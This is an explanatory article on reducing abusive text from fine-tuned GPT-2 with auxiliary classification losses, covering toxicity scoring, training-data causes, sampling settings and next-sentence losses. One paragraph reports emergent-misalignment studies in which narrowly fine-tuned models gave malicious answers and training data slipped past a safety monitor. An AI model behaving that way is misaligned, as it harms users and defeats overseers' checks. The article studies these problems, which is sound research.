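# Auxiliary classification losses as a way to reduce abusive text from fine-tuned GPT-2

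## What is an auxiliary classification loss, and how is abusive output measured?

An auxiliary classification loss is a second training objective added to a language model's main one, which is to predict the next word of a text. The added objective is to sort texts into classes, such as toxic and clean. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, sometimes writes insults, slurs or threats, often as a few words inside an otherwise ordinary passage. Researchers have added auxiliary classification losses to GPT-2 in the hope that training it to distinguish abuse from other writing will also make it produce less abuse.

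### GPT-2 and fine-tuning

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a network trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The text came from about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to, and some of those pages were toxic. During 2019 OpenAI released four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The original paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), gives slightly lower counts, so the smallest model is also called "117M" in the literature.

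GPT-2 works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs GPT-2 again.

Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in a human-written text, the program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that GPT-2 gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average of these values is the language-modelling loss, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. If the next token in the training text is part of a slur, the loss counts it as correct, as it would any other token.

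Fine-tuning continues this training from the released parameters on a smaller, chosen body of text. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, after which it could write reviews for a given star rating and product category.

### Adding a second loss

Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, describe GPT-2 as a transformer with a head on top. The transformer is a stack of layers that turns each token and the tokens before it into a long list of numbers. The smallest model has 12 layers and the largest has 48. The head is a single small layer that turns those numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

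An experimenter can attach a second head to the same stack. A classification head takes the same list of numbers and outputs one score per class. In the smallest GPT-2, the list has 768 entries, so a head for two classes needs only about 1,500 parameters, compared with 124 million in the rest of the network. The transformer layers feed both heads, so they are called shared layers.

Training then minimises a joint loss:

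L = L_LM + λ L_aux

L_LM is the language-modelling loss. L_aux is the auxiliary loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classification head assigns to the correct class. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the classification task counts. At λ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. As λ increases, the same gain in classification can offset a larger drop in next-token accuracy.

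Classification-loss weights from different papers are hard to compare because the balance between the two tasks also depends on the size of each loss and how it is calculated. Even at λ = 1, the tasks may have unequal influence. GPT-2's language-modelling loss is normally about 3 per token, while a two-class head that guesses at random starts at 0.69. The balance also depends on whether a program averages or sums the token losses. Kwak and colleagues sum them and add the classification loss with no weight, so a 100-token text contributes about a hundred prediction terms and one classification term. The λ in their paper scales a different term, a penalty that holds parameters near earlier values.

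The auxiliary loss can affect what GPT-2 writes only by changing layers on which the token head also relies. At each training step, every parameter in the shared layers moves by an amount that combines the two losses:

change ∝ −(∂L_LM/∂θ + λ ∂L_aux/∂θ)

Here θ is the parameter, and each fraction measures how steeply a loss rises as θ increases. If the experimenter freezes the shared layers, so that training cannot change them, the classification head can still learn its task but has no effect on the generated text. Training the shared layers may not affect the text either, because they can learn to separate toxic from clean text more sharply while the token head still assigns slurs the same probability. Experiments are needed to determine whether better recognition leads to cleaner output.

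Two kinds of auxiliary loss are relevant here. A next-sentence loss trains the model to distinguish the sentence or reply that actually followed a context from false ones. A discrimination loss trains it to tell toxic from non-toxic text, using examples labelled by people or a classifier.

The next-sentence task is older than GPT-2. Munoz Montesinos (2020) explains in *Modern Methods of Text Generation* that the language model BERT was trained on pairs of sentences. In half the pairs, the second sentence followed the first in the original document, and in the other half it was chosen at random. The task needs no toxicity labels because the original document supplies the right answer. It also provides no information about which sentences are abusive, except to the extent that abusive sentences are unlikely to follow the sentence before them.

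After training, the experimenter can discard the classification head, and any remaining effect comes from the altered shared layers. Some methods instead keep a classifier and use its scores to steer the choice of each word during generation. A drop in toxicity under such a method does not by itself show that the added loss had an effect, because the steering is a separate intervention.

### Scoring toxicity

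Experiments in this field produce far more text than people can read. Generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, for example, yields 250,000 passages. Researchers therefore score the text with a classifier, most often the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, but most experiments report only the toxicity score.

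By convention, a text counts as toxic if its Perspective API score is 0.5 or higher. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, checked the scores against their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 passages generated by GPT-2. They read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye Perspective API* because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic.

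According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026, with no support for moving to a replacement. Some researchers already use Detoxify, an open classifier that they can run on their own machines.

Gehman and colleagues created RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for generating text that the classifier can score. It contains about 100,000 sentence beginnings from English web pages. They scored sentences with Perspective and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, so toxic sentences were far more common than on the web. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt, which averaged about 12 tokens. Toxicity was usually in only one half of a sentence, so about 77,000 of the prompts are non-toxic by themselves and 22,000 are toxic.

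In the standard test, the model continues each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time. Chance enters at every token, so the 25 continuations differ. Perspective scores them all, and two summary figures follow:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. It describes how bad the worst output tends to be.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It describes how often a toxic output turns up at all.

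Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones for the smallest GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The corresponding toxicity probabilities were 0.48 and 0.88.

### What 25 samples do to a rare event

A toxicity probability of 48% does not mean that GPT-2 is abusive about half the time. Suppose that every prompt had the same chance p of producing a toxic continuation, and that the draws were independent. The chance that all 25 come out clean is (1 − p)^25, so

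toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^25

With p = 2.6%, or about one toxic passage in 38, this comes to 48%, the figure that Gehman and colleagues found for innocuous prompts. By the same formula, a toxicity probability of 4% corresponds to a chance of about 0.16% per sample, or one passage in roughly 600.

| Continuations per prompt | Prompts with at least one toxic result, if p = 2.6% | The same, if p = 0.16% |
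|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 48% | 4% |

Two results are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of draws. This number can differ even within one paper. Gehman and colleagues drew 10 continuations per prompt for one especially slow method and 25 for the others, which makes the slow method look less toxic by comparison. Expected maximum toxicity also depends on the number of draws. With no prompt, GPT-2's average worst score was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

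Toxicity probability also doesn't change in proportion to the per-sample rate of toxic output. A fall from 48% to 4% cuts toxicity probability by a factor of 12, but the per-sample rate by a factor of about 16. Near the top of the scale, large relative differences in the per-sample rate produce much smaller ones in toxicity probability. The 88% for toxic prompts is less than twice the 48% for non-toxic prompts, but it corresponds to about 8% per sample, three times the non-toxic rate.

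The equal-chance assumption is certainly false, since some prompts lead to abusive text much more often than others. If the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, many of their 25 samples are toxic, but each prompt counts only once, so the true average rate per sample must be higher than 2.6%. In the extreme case, 48% of prompts would always lead to toxic text and the rest never would. The toxicity probability would still be 48%, but the average rate per sample would also be 48%.

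A direct measurement suggests that the actual figure is much closer to the low end. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) drew one continuation per prompt from the smallest GPT-2, with similar settings, and found that 4.2% of continuations from non-toxic prompts were toxic. If every prompt had carried a 4.2% risk, 25 draws would have given a toxicity probability of about 66%. Uneven risk across prompts probably explains much of the gap between 66% and 48%, though the 2026 test also used only a subset of the prompts and a later version of Perspective. The formula therefore gives only a rough conversion.

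### Perplexity as a stand-in for fluency

A model that answered every prompt with the same harmless phrase would have a toxicity probability of zero and no use. Detoxification experiments therefore report a measure of writing quality as well, nearly always perplexity. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(actual token))

Gehman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 18.04 for the smallest GPT-2 on unseen web text of the kind it had trained on. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to the model scoring it.

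Papers use perplexity in two ways. One is to compute the detoxified model's perplexity on human-written text, where a rise means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary language. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) does this with Wikipedia articles. The other is to use a separate, usually larger model to compute the perplexity of the detoxified model's output. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses a larger model from the same family.

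Perplexity measures fluency only indirectly. Broken text tends to have high perplexity because garbled grammar and sudden changes of subject contain tokens to which a good language model assigns low probability. Perplexity is appealing mostly because it takes seconds to compute and needs no human readers, but dull or repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

Results are best judged by the change from the unmodified model under the same conditions, because the absolute numbers mean little outside their own experiment. For example, unmodified GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) has a perplexity of 25.57 in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) but 4.13 in the tests by Saglam and Kalogerias, who set the sampling so that the model almost always picked its most likely token.

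### Why researchers still use GPT-2

GPT-2 is now a small research model. Its 2020 successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Researchers still often use GPT-2 for toxicity experiments, however. Surana and colleagues chose the smallest version because it took little compute to run, much earlier toxicity research had used it, and the companion models they needed already existed for it.

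Comparison with older work is by itself a strong reason to test on GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias tested six earlier methods but left four out of their trials on newer models because those four were so closely fitted to GPT-2. Recent papers often test both GPT-2 and newer models. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), for example, covers the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1-8B.

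GPT-2 is also convenient for studying a single added loss. OpenAI published its weights, so an experimenter can alter every layer, and the model never had the safety training that teaches chatbots to avoid abuse, which could obscure the effect of the loss. Size seems to matter little within the GPT-2 family: Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 0.47 on non-toxic prompts for both the small and the medium version. That is some reassurance about using the small version, but it does not establish that a loss that helps GPT-2 would help a much larger model that has already had safety training.

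## Why does a fine-tuned GPT-2 write abusive text?

GPT-2 learned to write abusive text from examples that people wrote. Its pretraining data included toxic pages, fine-tuning data often adds more, and the language-modelling loss rewards the model for predicting all of it. The prompt and the sampling method also affect how often the model produces abuse.

### Toxic pages in the pretraining data

Gehman and colleagues ran the Perspective API over WebText, the roughly 8 million pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and over OpenWebText, a public replica that other researchers had built similarly from Reddit links. They found that 4.3% of WebText was toxic, or roughly 340,000 pages, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText. The higher figure for WebText is odd because OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic forums).

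WebText doesn't record where each page was found, so Gehman and colleagues traced sources using the replica, which does. At least 2.3 million pages appear in both collections. Of these, at least 63,000 had been linked from subreddits that Reddit has since banned or restricted access to, and at least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability. These counts are minimums because the records of links and ratings were incomplete. In the replica, less reliable news sites also had a higher proportion of toxic pages.

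Toxic pages in the training data do not prove that the pages caused the toxic output, so Gehman and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the data while keeping the rest of the training the same. They continued training one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on about 150,000 pages from the most toxic 2% of the replica, and another copy on the same number from the least toxic 2%.

| Smallest GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on unseen WebText |
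|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33% | 48% | 18.04 |
| After more training on toxic pages | 93% | 77% | 18.53 |
| After more training on non-toxic pages | 9% | 23% | 18.57 |

The choice of fine-tuning text clearly matters, even when it is only 150,000 pages, or about 2% of GPT-2's original training data. A developer who fine-tunes on a modest amount of abusive text can therefore expect a much more abusive model. Fine-tuning on the clean pages also had a large effect, but the model still had a toxicity probability of 23% on harmless prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have memorised some toxic text, or that toxic examples are more salient in training and so harder to unlearn. They did not test either idea.

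### What a model learns from conversations

Developers who want GPT-2 to hold a conversation need text in which people answer one another, and online forums have plenty of it. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied what models learn from such text. They built ToxiChat, a data set of 2,000 Reddit threads selected so that offensive comments would be common. Half the threads came from subreddits known for toxicity, and they picked half because a classifier had flagged the last comment. For each thread, five crowd workers marked which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it.

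Human replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time and with safe comments 13% of the time. Individual workers often disagreed about what counted as agreement, but their combined labels matched a careful annotator's well on a sample of 40 threads. In an automated count over 5 million threads, agreement was also about three times as likely after an offensive comment as after a safe one.

Baheti and colleagues suspect that most people who dislike an offensive comment don't answer it, so the replies come mainly from people who agree with it. If so, a language model's training data is biased toward agreement with offensive comments, because next-token training can use only the replies that people posted.

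DialoGPT, a chatbot with GPT-2's architecture, shows how this carries over to a model. Its developers trained it on 147 million Reddit threads after removing those with offensive phrases. Even so, its replies were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. In 500 threads that ended with an offensive comment, a classifier flagged 29.6% of DialoGPT's replies as offensive, close to the 29.8% figure for Reddit users in a different set of 500 such threads.

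The filter did reduce profanity. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained any, compared with 66% of those by Reddit users. Many of the rest were personal attacks in ordinary words or agreed with someone else's insult, and a list of banned words doesn't catch either kind.

Other comment data has a similar effect on other models. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) describes a T5 model (a text generator from Google) that learned to write responses from a large collection of online comments. A second model marked individual words or phrases as toxic in 8.2% of the T5 model's outputs. The second model makes many mistakes, so the figure is approximate, but it is one of the few direct counts of abusive fragments rather than scores for whole passages.

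### Fine-tuning data that looks clean

Harmless data can also make a model more toxic, at least if the model has had safety training. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested this with Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. Google's small model Gemma-2-2B gave toxic output on 6.6% of their prompts before Google tuned it to follow instructions and 0.6% afterwards. Fine-tuning it for one pass over Dolly raised the rate to 6.0%.

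Loss of safety training may only partly explain the effect of fine-tuning on Dolly. The older Gemma-2B went from 1.1% to 8.8% after Dolly, well above the 5.0% of the version without instruction tuning. GPT-2 never had safety training, so losing it cannot explain GPT-2's abusive text.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that a small Llama model became far less harmful when fine-tuned on its own answers than when fine-tuned on human-written answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning on human-written answers from the Dolly dataset made a Mistral model's responses to requests for hate speech more toxic on average. It barely changed the toxicity of the Llama model's responses, but the Llama model complied with harmful requests more often.

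Work from 2025 and 2026 describes emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on subtly wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. A version without safety training did the same. They traced much of the effect to an internal feature that responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in WebText, and they think fine-tuning strengthens this feature because that lowers the training loss. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) likewise found that general misbehaviour reached a lower loss than the narrow kind. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment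 Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported that training data could pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. These experiments mostly concern malicious advice and intentions, so they are weak evidence about slurs from GPT-2. They suggest, however, that checking each fine-tuning text for toxicity is not enough.

### Abuse after harmless prompts

GPT-2 can write abusive text without a prompt. When it generated 25 texts this way, at least one was toxic about a third of the time, as the table above shows. Some innocuous prompts make abuse much more likely, though. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts after which all five of the models they tested, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, produced at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation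 mark or to break off in the middle of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Both make sense as triggers, because people swear more in speech than in prose and "full of" has a well-known vulgar ending.

Also, more than a third of the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are the openings of sentences that scored as toxic in full. About half of the benchmark's sentences are toxic by design, but only 22,000 of its prompts are, so at least 27,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must come from toxic sentences. A model that predicted the human endings perfectly would write a good deal of abuse on this test.

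The prompt affected the toxicity of text from CTRL, a larger model that takes a marker for the kind of text to write. With the Wikipedia marker and no prompt, CTRL's output was much less toxic than GPT-2's. With the same marker and the benchmark's non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 44%, close to GPT-2's 48%.

GPT-2's continuations contain somewhat more swearing when the prompt contains swearwords, although the correlation is weak (0.17). One slur can also make another more likely within the same output, because insults often cluster in human writing.

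Chatbots also respond to harmless messages with abuse. For *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent a million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for hate speech, to two chatbots trained partly on Reddit. They scored the posts and replies for toxicity with Perspective. The smaller chatbot, BlenderBot-small, gave a toxic reply to a non-toxic post in 5.2% of all its exchanges, and to a toxic post in 3.2%.

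| Chatbot | Toxic replies after non-toxic posts | Toxic replies after toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-small | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| TwitterBot | 3.7% | 15.3% |

The table converts those shares into rates for each kind of post. A toxic post is more likely to draw a toxic reply, but non-toxic posts are more than twice as common, so they led to 62% of BlenderBot-small's toxic replies. Toxic replies to non-toxic posts were much rarer when the posts came from four ordinary subreddits, making up between 0.5% and 1.5% of all exchanges.

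The non-toxic posts that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot-small were often about race, gender or politics, and many were questions. On a board like this one, some of those posts were probably hostile in ways that Perspective did not detect.

### How sampling settings change the output

The program that draws the tokens need not follow GPT-2's probabilities exactly. The usual settings all make unlikely tokens rarer:

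- Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If a common word has a probability of 20% and a slur has 1%, the ratio is 20 to 1 at T = 1 and 400 to 1 at T = 0.5.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Beam search works differently. It keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the one with the highest probability as a whole.

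Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, compared sampling settings on GPT-2 Large. They used 5,000 short-story prompts and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and generated up to 200 tokens per output. On the story prompts, toxicity fell with a lower temperature and rose with a larger k. Raising p made no difference until it reached 0.9, the value Gehman and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues conclude that after an ordinary prompt, toxic tokens are mostly in the least likely 10% of the probability mass.

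After a toxic prompt, the pattern reversed, because abuse is then a likely continuation and settings that favour likely tokens produce more of it. The average toxicity score was 0.49 at k = 10 and 0.47 at k = 40. Beam search increased toxicity, especially when it kept many partial texts. A setting that limits abuse for one user can therefore increase it for another. The effects of k in this range are small, though. On story prompts, the average was 0.22 at k = 10 and 0.21 at both k = 20 and k = 40.

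Xu and colleagues also argue that GPT-2 amplifies the toxicity of its training data. WebText samples, also cut to 200 tokens, had an average toxicity score of 0.133, compared with about 0.21 for GPT-2's stories. They suggest this is because GPT-2 spreads probability more evenly over tokens than WebText does, which makes rare toxic tokens too likely.

There are reasons to doubt this. Fiction has villains, quarrels and violence, so human-written stories might also score above an average web page, but Xu and colleagues did not score any for comparison. The proposed cause also does not fit their results very well. Top-k sampling with k = 10 removes nearly all rare tokens, yet the stories it produced still scored 0.22. The experiment shows that output can be more toxic than expected from the training corpus, but the choice of story prompts may account for much of the gap.

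### Why the language-modelling loss offers no remedy

Suppose that in some context, people continue with a slur 2% of the time. If GPT-2 gives the slur probability p, its average loss on the choice between the slur and everything else is

loss = −0.02 log p − 0.98 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.098, when p = 0.02, which means the model uses the slur exactly as often as people did. A model that cut the slur's probability to 0.1% would have a loss of 0.139, and training would push the probability back up. The 2025 paper *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* assumes this when it trains a model on toxic Reddit text with the ordinary loss and treats the result as the upper limit for unsafe output.

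The individual training steps show why clean text is such a weak corrective. For a token with probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the token head's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, is

p − 1 if the token is the actual next one, and p if it is not

If a slur with a probability of 0.1% appears in the training text, the training step raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.999. If another word appears instead, the step lowers the slur's score by an amount proportional to only 0.001, so it takes about a thousand clean examples in that context to offset one abusive example. This may be part of why GPT-2 still produced abuse after Gehman and colleagues trained it further on non-toxic pages.

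The loss is also nearly useless as a warning sign. In their results table, the copy trained on toxic pages had a perplexity of 18.53 on unseen web text, and the copy trained on non-toxic pages had 18.57 on the same text. The first copy's average loss per token was therefore about 0.002 lower, even though its toxicity probability on harmless prompts was 77%, compared with 23% for the second.

A developer cannot use labelled examples of abuse with this loss alone, because its formula does not include labels and it trains the model to imitate every text it is given. The developer can filter the abusive examples out of the training data, but then the model gets no information about what was wrong with them.

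Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT only on replies that a classifier had judged safe. In threads that ended with an offensive comment, the share of its replies that were offensive fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but the share that agreed with the comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. "I agree" is a safe reply in most conversations, and nothing in the training marked it as a bad reply to an offensive comment. When they restricted the training data to replies that were both safe and neutral, agreement fell to 9.0%.

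A model needs more than the language-modelling loss to learn from bad examples. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) adds a term that penalises the model for assigning high probability to sequences labelled as bad, and *DIRECTOR* (2022) adds a classifier head that learns from both good and bad examples.

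## Does training GPT-2 to pick the true next sentence reduce abuse?

A next-sentence loss is easy to add because it needs no toxicity labels. No published study appears to have tested whether it reduces abuse by measuring GPT-2's toxicity with and without it. The formula gives no direct reason to expect a reduction, but there is a plausible indirect reason. Experiments on coherence and repetition give some idea of how large the benefit could be.

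### The TransferTransfo recipe

In *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) described a method for training chatbots that later work applied to GPT-2. They fine-tuned GPT-2's predecessor, the original GPT, which has the same number and size of layers as the smallest GPT-2. They trained it on PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowd workers. Each worker played a character described in a short profile, with facts such as a liking for skiing, and tried to get to know the other.

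Each training example is a single text with these parts in order:

- the speaker's profile, usually four to six sentences
- the last three to five messages of the conversation
- a candidate reply
- a special marker that ends the text

The input for each token is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the profile, the first speaker or the second speaker.

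The program makes several copies of the example that differ only in the reply. One copy has the true reply, and the others have false replies, between two and six of them, drawn at random from other conversations. The classification head is a single linear layer that turns the numbers at the end marker into one score per copy. The marker has to come last because each token in GPT can draw only on the tokens before it. The scores s then become probabilities:

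p(true reply) = e^(s_true) / (sum of e^s over all candidates)

The next-sentence loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Wolf and colleagues gave the language-modelling loss a weight of 2 and added the two losses:

L = 2 L_LM + L_next

Only the ratio affects the balance between the tasks, so this corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the joint loss given earlier.

Wolf and colleagues' model picked the true reply from 20 candidates 80.7% of the time on the hidden test set of a chatbot competition. Its perplexity was 16.28, compared with 29.8 for the better of the two baselines scored on that set. These results are weak evidence about the effect of the next-sentence loss, because the model also benefited from GPT's pretraining and Wolf and colleagues did not report a run without the loss.

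They also used the classification head while generating replies. The program kept four partial replies at a time and ranked the finished ones by a mix of their probability and next-sentence score. Giving the score more weight made replies stick more closely to the profile and vary less. An improvement in the replies could therefore have come from this selection step, even if the training had no effect on the token head.

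Budzianowski and Vulić (2019), in *Hello, It's GPT-2*, applied the same method to the small and medium GPT-2, training them on conversations with a booking assistant. They kept the double weight on the language-modelling loss and chose two candidates per example after trying one, two, four and six. If that count includes the true reply, a single candidate always has a probability of 1 and a loss of 0, so they also tried training without the next-sentence loss. They published results only for the settings they chose.

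### What the loss rewards

Suppose that someone writes "I finally passed my driving test." The true reply is "Well done, was it your first try?" and the false one, from another conversation, is "I have two cats and a parrot." If the head gives them scores of 2.0 and 0.5, then

p(true reply) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82

loss = −log 0.82 = 0.20

The slope of the loss is p − 1 = −0.18 with respect to the true reply's score and +0.18 with respect to the false one's. A training step therefore raises the true reply's score and lowers the false one's.

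Now suppose the real reply in the training data had been "Nobody cares, you idiot." The formula depends only on the scores and which reply was real, so with the same scores, the probability is still 0.82, the loss is still 0.20, and the training step raises the insult's score.

A model that gives insults low scores has a higher loss when the true reply is an insult. If the insult scores 0.5 and the remark about pets scores 2.0, the insult has a probability of 0.18 and the loss is 1.70, more than eight times as high as before. The slope of the loss with respect to the insult's score is now −0.82, so training pushes that score up about four and a half times as strongly as before.

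How often this happens depends on the data. It should be rare in PERSONA-CHAT, where crowd workers were making polite conversation. But in the Reddit sample described earlier, Baheti and colleagues found that about 30% of users' replies in threads ending with an offensive comment were themselves offensive. A next-sentence loss on those threads would count these offensive replies as correct answers.

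### How the loss can reach the output

Like any auxiliary loss, the next-sentence loss can change the text only through the shared parameters. Let z be the token head's raw score for some token, such as a slur, in some context. One training step with a small learning rate η changes z by approximately

Δz ≈ −η λ × (sum over shared parameters θ of ∂z/∂θ × ∂L_next/∂θ)

plus whatever the language-modelling loss contributes. Each term multiplies the effect of a parameter on the slur's score by its effect on the next-sentence loss.

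If the experimenter freezes every shared parameter, the sum has no terms, so Δz is zero. A classifier on frozen layers can change the text only if the program uses the classifier's scores during generation, as DIRECTOR does.

In GPT-2, the shared parameters include the transformer layers and the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a widely used implementation, describes a ready-made version with a token head and a multiple-choice head. The token head uses the same table of weights as the input embeddings, so the next-sentence loss changes the token head whenever it changes the embeddings. This can happen even if an experimenter freezes all 12 transformer layers, so a proper frozen control must freeze the embeddings too.

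When the shared parameters are trainable, Δz is usually not zero, but it can be positive or negative depending on how the network represents the slur and the features that identify a true reply. If the same internal features raise both the slur's score and the true reply's score, training on the next-sentence task makes the slur more likely. The loss has no term for abuse, so nothing in it consistently pushes the model towards less abuse.

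The effect also shrinks as the task gets easier. When the model gives the true reply a probability of p = 0.99, the slopes of the loss with respect to the scores are only 0.01 in size, compared with 0.5 when two candidates tie. Once the model can reliably pick the true reply, for whatever reason, the loss has almost no further influence on the shared layers.

### The case for an indirect benefit

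The loss could still reduce abuse by teaching the model to match the tone of the conversation. In an invented data set, 80% of messages are civil and 20% are hostile, and abuse makes up 5% of replies to civil messages and 30% of replies to hostile ones. Overall, 10% of replies are abusive, so a false reply drawn at random has a 10% chance of being abusive.

With one true and one false candidate, abuse helps to tell them apart only if exactly one of them is abusive. After a civil message, this happens in 14% of pairs:

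- the false reply is the abusive one in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of pairs
- the true reply is the abusive one in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of pairs

An abusive reply is therefore a false one about two-thirds of the time, so the classification head should learn to give abuse a lower score. If this training makes the shared layers represent more clearly that an insult doesn't fit the context, the token head might use that information and produce fewer insults after civil prompts. There is room for improvement because most of BlenderBot-small's toxic replies in the 4chan experiment were responses to non-toxic posts.

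After a hostile message, the same calculation shows that only the false reply is abusive in 7% of pairs and only the true reply is abusive in 27%. When exactly one reply is abusive, it is therefore the true one about four times out of five. The training would then encourage insults in a hostile conversation, even though it discourages them in a polite one. Gehman and colleagues showed, using toxic and non-toxic prompts, that GPT-2 already follows the tone of its prompt, and the next-sentence loss would probably strengthen this tendency.

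There is a further difficulty. When the false replies come at random from the whole data set, the scores that minimise the loss are, up to a constant for each context,

s = log [ p(reply given the context) / p(reply in general) ]

In the invented data set, being abusive adds log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 to a reply's score after a civil message and log(0.30/0.10) = +1.10 after a hostile one. The language-modelling loss already trains the model to estimate the numerator of each fraction. A perfect language model of this data would write abusive replies to 5% of civil messages, and the next-sentence task contains no information that would lower this rate. The next-sentence loss can help only where GPT-2's estimates are poor, for example if it writes insults after civil messages more often than people do.

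Training GPT-2 to pick the true next sentence may well reduce stray abusive fragments. *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation* (2020) offers the most relevant evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on five-sentence stories and added a head that sorted stories into four classes: genuine stories, stories with shuffled sentences, stories with one sentence replaced by a sentence from elsewhere, and stories with a repeated sentence. A program created the three damaged types. The researchers applied the language-modelling loss only to the genuine stories, so the model was not trained to write the damaged ones. The classification loss had a weight of 0.05.

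The full system was also trained on common-sense facts, but the researchers tested a version without only the classification loss. With the loss, 21.9% of the stories repeated a four-token phrase, compared with 24.4% without it. Human judges compared 200 pairs of stories and found the version with the loss more logical in 48.5% of cases and less logical in 25.5%. Grammar did not differ significantly. An auxiliary loss with its own head can therefore change what GPT-2 writes, even at a low weight.

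The evidence that the loss reduces stray material is much weaker. The researchers' story classifier put 1.86% of the generated stories in the replaced-sentence class when GPT-2 was trained with the loss, and 2.02% when it was trained without it. They give a sample size of 1,000 stories for this test, so the difference is about two stories, which could easily be chance.

Even if the difference is real and abuse would fall by the same proportion, about 8%, the per-sample rate from the simple model used earlier would drop from 2.6% to 2.4%, and toxicity probability would drop from 48% to about 45%. Further training on non-toxic pages lowered toxicity probability to 23% in Gehman and colleagues' experiment.

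An abusive fragment is also harder to catch than a replaced sentence. The story classifier averages the numbers for all the tokens in a story, about 63, so a single slur directly contributes less than 2% of the average, although it also affects the numbers for later tokens. Many abusive fragments look like a single wrong word in a sentence that otherwise fits, and none of the false stories contained an error of that kind.

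### Next-sentence and sentence-order losses on GPT-2

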